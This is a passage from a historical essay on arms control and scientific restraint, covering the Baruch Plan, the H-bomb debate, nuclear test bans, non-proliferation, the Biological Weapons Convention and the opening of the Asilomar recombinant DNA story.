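One explanation, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) attributes to Boudreaux and colleagues, is that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Baruch's changes made that suspicion easier to hold, but they can't fully explain the rejection, because the consultants' original version also let America keep its bombs until late in the process. *Pravda*'s first detailed attack on Baruch concentrated on this point, and it could have made the same complaint about the earlier plan.

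A second explanation is that Stalin would have refused any terms. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up America's. Gromyko took part in these events and had a reputation to protect, but his account fits the speed of the Soviet project.

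Officials in Washington also had too little reason to bargain, because they expected to keep their lead for many years. Groves compared American and Soviet industry to an automobile and an oxcart, and believed the Soviets lacked good uranium. Secrecy also misled the government's own planners. In January 1946 a military staff committee drew up a war plan that assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven.

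Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes to ensure the failure of international control, and that better negotiators would probably have failed too. Of the obstacles they describe, the conflict between openness and safety seems the hardest to remove. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb. Moscow had some reason to worry about that. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviets would accept the Baruch Plan or lose their atomic plants to American bombs, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke in favour of threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in remote scenarios, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 or both sides having equal military strength. They also warn that this is a single case and that the Soviet evidence is thin. With so many causes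 of failure, it is hard to tell which would have been enough alone.

Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the Baruch Plan with influencing later nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian material out of weapons. But the plan did not slow work on the bomb, as the United States and the Soviet Union continued their programmes throughout the talks. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

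### The advisers' report of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. In response, some scientists and politicians proposed building the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", as fast as possible. The Super would get much of its energy by fusing light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, which required temperatures that only an atomic bomb could produce. Its advocates, the most persistent of whom was Edward Teller, thought it might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Physicists had worked on the theory for seven years without practical success.

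The US Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that Lilienthal now chaired, asked its scientific advisers for their view. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met in Washington on 29 and 30 October with Oppenheimer in the chair, and heard from diplomats, intelligence officers and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Eight of its nine members attended. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe, but had written beforehand that although he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super, he could not conclude that the country should forgo it.

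All eight wanted more atomic bombs and a greater variety of them. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years, but they all hoped to avoid developing one and opposed an all-out programme at that moment. They disagreed over how firmly America should commit itself to not building one, and set out their reasons in two annexes.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They argue in the excerpts in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military gain. The Soviets might build one first, but the six argued that an American programme would not deter them, and that if they ever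 used one, America could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs. They also argued that by refusing to build it, America could set an example that limited "the totality of war".

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language but asked for a weaker commitment. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted Truman to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong. But they proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in pledging not to develop such weapons, and that American restraint depend on the Soviet response. Even without inspectors, they argued, the United States could probably detect another power's test from a distance, and could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

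Their proposal avoided the obstacle that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, which was Stalin's unwillingness to let foreigners into his plants. A very large explosion can be detected from abroad. A government could do research and build parts in secret, but it could hardly rely on an untested bomb of an entirely new kind. The pledge would therefore have left each side free to prepare for a test, and would have exposed only the test itself. It asked for much less than Baruch had, and was probably much easier to check.

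The majority's strong language later hurt Oppenheimer. In 1954, at the hearing that ended his access to secret work, he said the committee had made clear that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. The government's lawyer then read him the sentence in the majority's annex saying that a super bomb should never be produced. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints the exchange, in which Oppenheimer conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort.

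### The case for building it

Three of the five atomic energy commissioners, including Lilienthal, sided with the advisers, but the Commission still referred the matter to Truman. In their memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners describe a bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more and say that they cannot finally settle such a question themselves.

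Teller gave his main reason in a 1945 letter to Fermi, where he argued that scientists could delay the weapon but not prevent it (discussed in Galison and Bernstein 1989). If so, American restraint would determine only who got it first. He also rejected the advisers' claim to moral authority. In March 1950 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that scientists should find out how nature works, and that the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build or use a hydrogen bomb.

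Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who pressed hardest for the Super, wrote to Truman in November that it was unwise to renounce a weapon an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. He did not think a government of atheists would give it up on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs wrote in January that America would be in an intolerable position if only the Soviets had the bomb, and that it was foolish to call one weapon more immoral than another, since war itself was immoral.

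Both camps accepted that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb, but they disagreed about how much it would matter if America had only atomic ones. The advisers judged this by the damage each side could do, and a few hundred atomic bombs can destroy a country's cities. The Joint Chiefs also cared about what allies and enemies would believe, and a demonstration of the larger bomb might have frightened them regardless of how much damage each side could do. The advisers had no good answer to this, but the Joint Chiefs did not show that a Soviet monopoly would come soon, or that America could not end it quickly.

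On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary for a few minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb and, when told they could, said America had no choice. He announced that day that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Few people had taken part in the debate, which was mostly secret. Nobody had asked Moscow whether it would accept a mutual pledge not to build one, though Fermi and Rabi had wanted the decision to depend on the answer.

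### How a better design changed the argument

Truman had approved a bomb that nobody knew how to build. In the 1949 design, an atomic bomb would ignite one end of a cylinder of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the burning would spread to the other end. Physicists had to work out whether the reaction would sustain itself, much as they had in 1942 when they studied whether a bomb could ignite the air, though this time they needed it to spread. Los Alamos (1950) reported in August that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear (fusion) weapon was feasible or economically sensible.

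Calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others made the design look worse, because it would need large amounts of tritium, an even heavier and very scarce form of hydrogen. A reactor uses about one neutron to make an atom of either tritium or plutonium, but the plutonium atom is about 80 times heavier, so making a gram of tritium means forgoing about 80 grams of plutonium for atomic bombs. In 1949 the advisers could therefore object on practical as well as moral grounds, because making tritium for a Super that might never work would reduce the supply of plutonium for proven weapons.

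Early in 1951 Ulam proposed using the energy of an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Nuclei in dense fuel collide more often, so more of them fuse before the explosion blows the fuel apart. Teller realised that the bomb's radiation could compress the fuel. When the weapon scientists and their advisers met at Princeton in June, the technical objections to a hydrogen bomb largely disappeared. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that the earlier programme had made so little technical sense that one could also argue against wanting the bomb even if it worked. He called the new programme "technically so sweet" that one could not argue about it.

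Most of the organised opposition inside the government faded once the design looked good, although the moral character of the bomb had not changed and the advisers had never called the weapon impossible. Oppenheimer's explanation suggests that the moral case had owed much of its influence to technical doubt.

### The proposal to postpone the first test

The last serious attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb before its first test came in 1952. That spring Acheson, now secretary of state, appointed five consultants on disarmament, including Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy head of the CIA. Los Alamos was preparing to test the new design, code-named Mike, at Eniwetok in the Pacific that autumn. The panel considered postponing the test and seeking an agreement with the Soviets that neither side would ever test a hydrogen bomb.

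This test ban would not have required a survey of mines or an international owner. Each side could watch for the other's explosions, as Fermi and Rabi had proposed, and could quickly resume testing if it detected one. Neither would have had to reveal a secret or give up a weapon it already had. Bush, who pressed the case to Acheson, also thought it wrong to hold the test just before a presidential election, since the next president would have to live with the result. Panel members worried too that Soviet scientists might learn from the fallout. Postponement would have been valuable because the United States could still test later if the talks failed, but could not take back a test once the world knew it had worked.

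Officials at the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission objected that a delay would disrupt the programme and might give the Soviets time to catch up. In October the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, told a meeting of senior officials to put the idea out of their minds. Truman would have welcomed a technical reason to wait until after the election, but he did not order a delay. Mike exploded on 1 November, three days before the vote.

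McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary, later argued in The New York Review of Books that the United States and the Soviet Union may have missed a great opportunity for workable arms control. He pointed out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. As a participant he had a stake in this view, but he was right that America's refusal to ask left it with no evidence of how the Soviets would have answered.

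### How long the United States could have waited

As the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory from 1952, the physicist Herbert York helped build the hydrogen bombs he later wrote about. After the government declassified most of the 1949 report, he asked in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) what would have happened had Truman followed his advisers and the Soviets gone ahead with the bomb anyway. His counterfactual depends on the following dates.

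| Date | Test | Explosive force, in millions of tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | American "Mike", the first of the new design, too heavy for any bomber | 10.4 |
| 16 November 1952 | American "King", an atomic bomb without fusion | 0.5 |
| 12 August 1953 | First Soviet bomb to use fusion, of a simpler design with limited power | 0.4 |
| 1 March 1954 | American "Bravo", a type that led to bombs aircraft could carry | 15 |
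| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet bomb comparable to the new American design, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 |

York assumed that America would have kept improving its atomic bombs, and that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have started an urgent American hydrogen bomb programme. The Soviet bomb was no stronger than King, so America would not have been behind at that point. In the alternative York considered most probable, the Soviets would not have had Mike to motivate them or its fallout to study for clues, and would not have tested a true superbomb until 1957 or 1958, well after the Americans. In his worst plausible case, they would still have tested one in November 1955, as they actually did.

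The actual pace of the American programme gives a rough check on the worst case. Los Alamos took about 20 months to get from the new design to Mike, and 36 to get to Bravo. If it had started in August 1953 with that design in hand, it could have matched Mike in April 1955, before the Soviets, but Bravo only in August 1956, nine months after the Soviets. If it had still needed to find the design, it is fairer to count from Truman's decision, which came 33 months before Mike and 49 before Bravo. On that schedule, the equivalent tests would have come in May 1956 and September 1957. America might have gone anywhere from a few months to almost two years without a match for the Soviet weapon. It would also have had a far larger stock of atomic bombs throughout, and a single successful test would not have given the Soviets an arsenal of hydrogen bombs.

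York's conclusion that the risk was small therefore depends on whether Americans would have found the new design without a large programme. He could reply that work on improved atomic bombs would have continued and that a rush after 1953 might have gone faster. Critics could answer that Ulam and Teller found their idea while trying to rescue a failing design, which few people would have been studying if Truman had said no.

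The case for postponing in 1952 was stronger, because Los Alamos already had the design. Bravo followed Mike by 16 months, so even if the Soviets had kept to their historical schedule, America could have delayed Mike by about 20 months, until July 1954, and still tested a bomb like Bravo by November 1955. The Soviet test of August 1953 would have come nine months into the delay, early enough to serve as a warning. American officials could not know the Soviet schedule in 1952, but they could have postponed Mike for only a few months at first and watched for Soviet tests.

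York thought the chance that restraint would have stopped the superbomb altogether was much less than even, but he still considered a small risk worth running for such a large benefit. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs and later became the country's best-known dissident, denied in his memoirs that there had been any such chance. He wrote that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, already understood the weapon's potential and would have pressed on, taking an American halt for a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness.

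The dates partly support him. Sakharov had started on the weapon in 1948, well before Truman's announcement. He also undermines York's point about fallout. He recalls that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after an American test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. But Soviet physicists found their version of the new design only in the spring of 1954, around the time of Bravo, and just knowing that the Americans had succeeded may have spurred them on. York's guess of a two- or three-year delay could be right, though little evidence supports those exact figures.

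If Sakharov was right, the hope behind the 1949 proposal was mistaken, but the risk was no greater than York said, because York had already assumed that the Soviets would ignore American restraint. Sakharov was also describing Stalin and Beria specifically. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test, and his successors arrested Beria in June. Had Truman postponed the test, his successor could have offered the new Soviet leaders a ban while each country still had a first hydrogen bomb test to give up. The new leaders tested Sakharov's first bomb that August, but by then the Americans had already tested theirs.

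## Test bans and the ban on biological weapons, 1955–2026

The test ban that Vannevar Bush and his fellow consultants proposed in 1952 needed no inspectors, because each side could detect the other's explosions from abroad. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain adopted part of the proposal, and they largely kept to it. In 1972 the same three governments signed a ban on biological weapons, which nobody can detect from abroad, and soon afterwards the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its programme. These two bans are the closest the Cold War came to a test of how much restraint depends on verification, though the comparison is imperfect because governments also wanted nuclear weapons far more than biological ones.

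### Fallout and the first appeals

The American Bravo test of March 1954 spread radioactive ash over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose crew fell ill. One of them died that September. Before the test, few people outside the weapons laboratories had thought much about fallout, the radioactive debris that the wind carries away from an explosion.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) cited the fishermen in warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Einstein signed it a few days before he died, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell released it in London that July. The other nine signatories included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had refused Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939, and Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944. The signatories wanted governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their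 purposes, but no government renounced war in response. They did not ask for a test ban, and they welcomed a treaty against hydrogen bombs "only as a first step", arguing that both sides would start building the bombs as soon as war broke out.

The manifesto also called for a conference of scientists from both sides. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, political and organisational difficulties delayed it for two years. In July 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists, three of them Soviet, to meet at his retreat in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Russell favoured a world government with a monopoly of force, but according to Sundaram's *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023), the Pugwash conferences grew into a loose association of national groups. The conferences had no power over any government, but they let weapons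 experts from both sides discuss technical problems privately.

In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, who had also signed the manifesto, asked scientists to support a much narrower goal, an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Only three governments were testing at the time, and each could grant the request by stopping something that everyone could see.

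Pauling based his case largely on fallout. Fallout contains strontium-90, which behaves in the body like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk, and settles in children's bones and teeth. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers collected tens of thousands of baby teeth, and in 1961 they reported that strontium levels had risen in children born during the 1950s. Edward Teller replied to Pauling that fallout added very little to the radiation people receive from nature.

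The two men could both have been right about the dose. A United Nations scientific committee later estimated that fallout gave the average person 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, the worst year, or about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. Radiation safety experts usually assume that the risk of a fatal cancer rises by about 5% per sievert (1,000 millisieverts), however small the dose. On that assumption, the fallout of 1963 gave each person about one chance in 180,000 of dying from it, or about 18,000 deaths among 3.2 billion people. Nobody has proved that the assumption holds at such low doses. Those deaths also couldn't be told apart from other cancer deaths, so the harm that Pauling's side was asking governments to count could only be calculated.

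### Whether a test could be hidden

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest test series so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked others to do the same. President Eisenhower had insisted since 1955 that he would discuss a test ban only as part of a wider disarmament package, according to Time. That spring his science advisers told him that a halt after America's summer tests would preserve its technical lead for several years. Both governments therefore found a halt most attractive just after they had tested. Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to let experts decide whether anyone could police a ban.

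The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the meeting as in effect between the Soviet Union and the West, since the Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegations played little part. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* announced at the time that both sides had agreed on a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the finding that supervision was technically possible, especially because the Soviet experts shared it. He offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October.

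The experts had been too confident that underground tests could be detected. Aircraft can collect debris from a bomb exploded in the air thousands of miles away, but a bomb buried deep enough leaves mainly a tremor, which instruments have to tell apart from earthquakes. The experts had relied mostly on data from a single American explosion. When the United States tested several more bombs underground that October, the tremors proved harder to identify than the experts had assumed, and the White House announced this in January 1959. American theorists then worked out that a large underground cavity would muffle an explosion. The Soviet negotiators had just signed an agreed report, and the Americans were now asking for more inspections than it had implied.

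The talks never recovered from this. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets answered that each country's own instruments were enough and that inspectors would spy. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, the US arms control agency's own history, gives this dispute as the reason a full ban was impossible in 1963.

### The moratorium and its collapse

Meanwhile, the three powers observed a testing moratorium from November 1958, based on public statements, with no treaty or control posts. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he did not resume it. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviets shot down an American spy plane, and the summit where the leaders had hoped to settle the test ban broke up. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe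 the pressure on both Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, to start testing again.

On 30 August 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began to wall off West Berlin, Khrushchev's government announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. It carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, and atmospheric testing the following April.

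Western instruments detected the Soviet tests promptly, but could not detect the months of preparation. Detection protected each side against secret tests, but either side could still resume testing openly, without cheating, when it was ready.

The pause seems mostly to have postponed tests. The three powers carried out 228 tests in the four years from 1955 to 1958 and 246 in the next four, even though they tested in only sixteen of those 48 months. The pause may still have prevented some tests, because the yearly total had more than doubled between 1957 and 1958 and might have kept climbing. But the negotiators were supposed to use the time to agree on a treaty, and they were still arguing about inspections when the pause ended.

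### The treaty of 1963 and the move underground

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Afterwards both leaders wanted a test ban, and they resumed negotiating over inspections. The month before the crisis, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting had jointly suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake recorders on each other's territory. In December Khrushchev offered three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten inspections and came down to seven, but neither side would concede more.

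Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and on 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which they could not check. The treaty needed no inspectors because governments could already detect most of the prohibited explosions from a distance, partly from the same drifting debris that put strontium into milk. The tests that frightened the public most were therefore also the easiest to police, a lucky coincidence that is rare with other technologies.

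The yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* add up as follows. "In the open" includes a few tests under water.

| Years | US, USSR and UK: in the open | US, USSR and UK: underground | France and China: in the open | France and China: underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 278 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1961–1963 | 179 | 114 | 1 | 5 |
| 1964–1980 | 0 | 877 | 69 | 61 |
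| 1981–1996 | 0 | 322 | 0 | 116 |

From 1964 the three powers tested only underground, but they exploded 1,199 bombs there, twice as many as in all their earlier tests. France and China refused to sign the treaty, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The National Security Archive (2013) published documents on American and Soviet underground tests that leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders after 1963. Both governments mostly kept quiet about each other's leaks.

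America's military chiefs had accepted the treaty on condition that vigorous underground testing continue. The National Security Archive judges that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground tests routine. That may overstate the treaty's role, since the Americans had already moved most of their tests underground in 1962. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of the bomb to other countries, because testing underground costs much more.

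The treaty succeeded as a measure against fallout. Its members obeyed it, it has lasted for more than sixty years, and radiation from fallout fell steeply after 1963. But it did almost nothing to slow the arms race, which Pauling and many others had wanted it to do.

### How many countries have the bomb

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless his government succeeded in negotiating a test ban. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

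The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gets much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and accepted inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the five that had it promised to help with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate an end to the arms race. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

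Kennedy's forecast can't show how much the treaty achieved, because he was describing what might happen if nobody acted. Many governments also had other reasons to forgo nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan had American protection, and many other states faced no threat that justified the expense. But inspections made it easier for neighbours to forgo them together, since each could see that the others' reactors were not supplying a weapons programme. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose argument Hatz summarises, think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. The treaty also appealed to the superpowers because it mainly restricted other countries.

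### The 1996 test ban and the threat to resume

A ban on underground tests came only after the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union stopped testing unilaterally in August 1985, but the United States refused to join it, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. The last Soviet test was in October 1990. Congress imposed a halt on American testing in 1992, and France and China carried out their last tests in 1996. By then seismologists could detect much smaller explosions than in 1963, but much of that improvement had come by 1985, so the end of the Cold War probably mattered more.

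The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It is still not in force, because it must be ratified by all 44 countries that had nuclear reactors or weapons when diplomats wrote it. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* counts 35 that have ratified it. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Even so, since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons, North Korea most recently in September 2017 (Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*).

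The treaty organisation runs more than 90% of its planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, but it can send inspectors to a suspicious site only once the treaty is in force. This leaves a gap in verifying very small explosions. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out one at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The available data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). President Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis". Russia and China deny testing in secret, and Russia has said it would test if the United States did, as Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* reports.

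By December 2026 no country had openly resumed nuclear testing. On 30 September the American nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the experiment imitated a muffled nuclear explosion. Negotiators in 1959 had worried that countries would hide tests this way.

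### Arsenals without a limit

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Since 2011 it had allowed each side to deploy at most 1,550 warheads on 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and to inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 it offered to observe the numerical limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but his government never formally answered.

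On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but woefully insufficient, because the five oldest nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

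Lewis (2026) suggests in *The 700 Club* that the presidents of the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two do. By the latest figures he gives, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, or 642 if it loaded every launcher, so no country would have to scrap any. Satellites can count missiles and bombers, so no country would have to admit inspectors. Satellites cannot see how many warheads each missile carries, and Lewis concedes that his limit would not stop China from building more warheads. Like the negotiators of the 1963 test ban, he limits only what outsiders can detect, with the same risk that the competition moves to what they can't. He presents the pledge as a way to gain time for talks before the buildup gets harder to stop.

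### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Russell had warned Einstein in a letter that germ warfare might soon become as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb, as Sundaram notes. The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War and had a stockpile. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would give them up completely, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence.

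Nixon's officials saw little military use for biological weapons. Disease acts slowly, depends on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States could also deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said in private that America would respond with them if anyone used germs against it. The military chiefs nevertheless wanted to keep the programme, and large trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work. They had little value for the United States mainly because it already had nuclear weapons, which were more reliable.

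The biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger from Harvard, pressed another argument on the administration. Few countries have nuclear weapons because building them requires a huge industry. Biological weapons are far cheaper, so a country with nuclear weapons has a strong reason to discourage them. If American laboratories showed that biological weapons worked, poorer countries could copy them and threaten a superpower at little cost. Unlike in a typical arms race, the United States could lose its advantage by going first.

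Nixon also needed a gesture to placate his critics. Thousands of sheep had died in Utah in 1968 after a nerve gas trial, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Renouncing biological weapons was a small concession, and he kept the tear gas and herbicides.

Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting to see what Moscow would do, because he thought America was better off without them whether or not the Soviet Union had them. His decision is therefore an exception to the rule that rivals need verification before they hold back. That rule applies when a government would want a weapon if its rival had it.

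### A convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but they may keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that peaceful or protective purposes justify. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment, so whether work is legal often depends on what its managers intend. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had rejected ordinary inspection of nuclear plants for the same reason.

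The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials knew they could not verify the ban, but they had already destroyed or were destroying their own stocks, and a weak treaty seemed better than none.

Around 1973 the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, which posed as a maker of civilian medicines, to work alongside its military laboratories. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later estimated that the whole weapons programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. Prominent Soviet biologists had promoted the programme, partly because military money could revive a field that Stalin's government had crippled by suppressing genetics. Alibek says he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued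 that American intelligence encouraged that belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons work. Historians dispute how much the false reports mattered, but without inspectors the Soviets had no good way to check them.

### How the Soviet programme came to light

In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory but could not prove it. Meselson examined the evidence in the 1980s and found the Soviet account plausible.

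In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied it but allowed visits to some sites. Alibek toured American facilities in December 1991, concluded that they contained no weapons programme, and defected the next year. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted both the programme and the military cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths. Meselson then led a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

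The Soviet breach became public only seventeen years after the convention took effect. By contrast, American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test within days. Even after 1992, Russia kept its main military laboratories closed to foreign visitors, and the US State Department maintains that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. From 1995 to 2001, diplomats drafted an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

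The Soviet Union carried on with its biological weapons programme after Nixon ended the American one, but it is hard to find a way in which the Soviet programme left the United States worse off than if both had continued. American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and the people the programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. The convention more clearly failed to protect everyone else. A secret programme of that size could have released something much worse than anthrax, which does not normally pass from person to person, and nobody outside could have known to object.

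### What the scientists' campaigns added

Pauling's Nobel Peace Prize was announced in October 1963, on the day the test ban took effect. Political leaders had more influence than Pauling on the treaty's timing. Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy offered one again in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused each time, although Pauling's petition was already public. He accepted in July 1963, after both countries had finished huge series of tests, the Cuban crisis had frightened their leaders, and he had quarrelled with China, which was working on its own bomb.

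The campaigns do help to explain why Western leaders kept making that offer. Nobody can see or taste strontium in milk, so the public would have been much less angry if scientists had not measured it and said what it might do. But scientists also disagreed in public, and Teller told the Senate in 1963 that the treaty would endanger the country. Evidence that parents could understand seems to have been what mattered.

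The same evidence limited what the campaigners won. Once the tests moved underground, milk became cleaner and much of the protest faded, although the superpowers were testing as much as before. Opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded similarly after the better design of 1951. People who oppose a technology because of a side effect may lose support once engineers fix it.

Meselson had no mass movement behind his argument about cheap weapons, though some 5,000 scientists had petitioned the government about chemical and biological weapons in 1967. He had access to Kissinger, and his case served American interests. Bohr also had access to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, but he was asking them to give up an advantage they valued. In the Soviet Union, biologists with access to the leadership argued for the weapons, and those who disagreed could not say so in public. Pasechnik and Alibek, the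 scientists who did most to expose the programme, had helped to run it.

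## The recombinant DNA pause and the Asilomar conference, 1973–1982

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked other biologists to suspend some kinds of gene splicing. Scientists who campaigned against nuclear tests had needed governments to act, but most of these biologists could stop without anyone's permission, because they chose their own experiments and did them at ordinary laboratory benches. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how the work could continue. Their recommendations became the basis of official rules. The accidents they feared never happened, but scientists still cite Asilomar as the leading example of researchers restraining themselves.

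### Gene splicing and the tumour virus

Gene splicing joins DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Biologists cut the DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria make to chop up the DNA of invading viruses. In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer's group at the University of California, San Francisco, found an especially useful one. As Time's *DOOMSDAY* explains, it cuts the two strands of the double helix at slightly different points, leaving a short "sticky" tail at each end. Any two tails made by this enzyme match, so a piece of frog DNA can join a piece of bacterial DNA. A biologist can then attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene as it multiplies.

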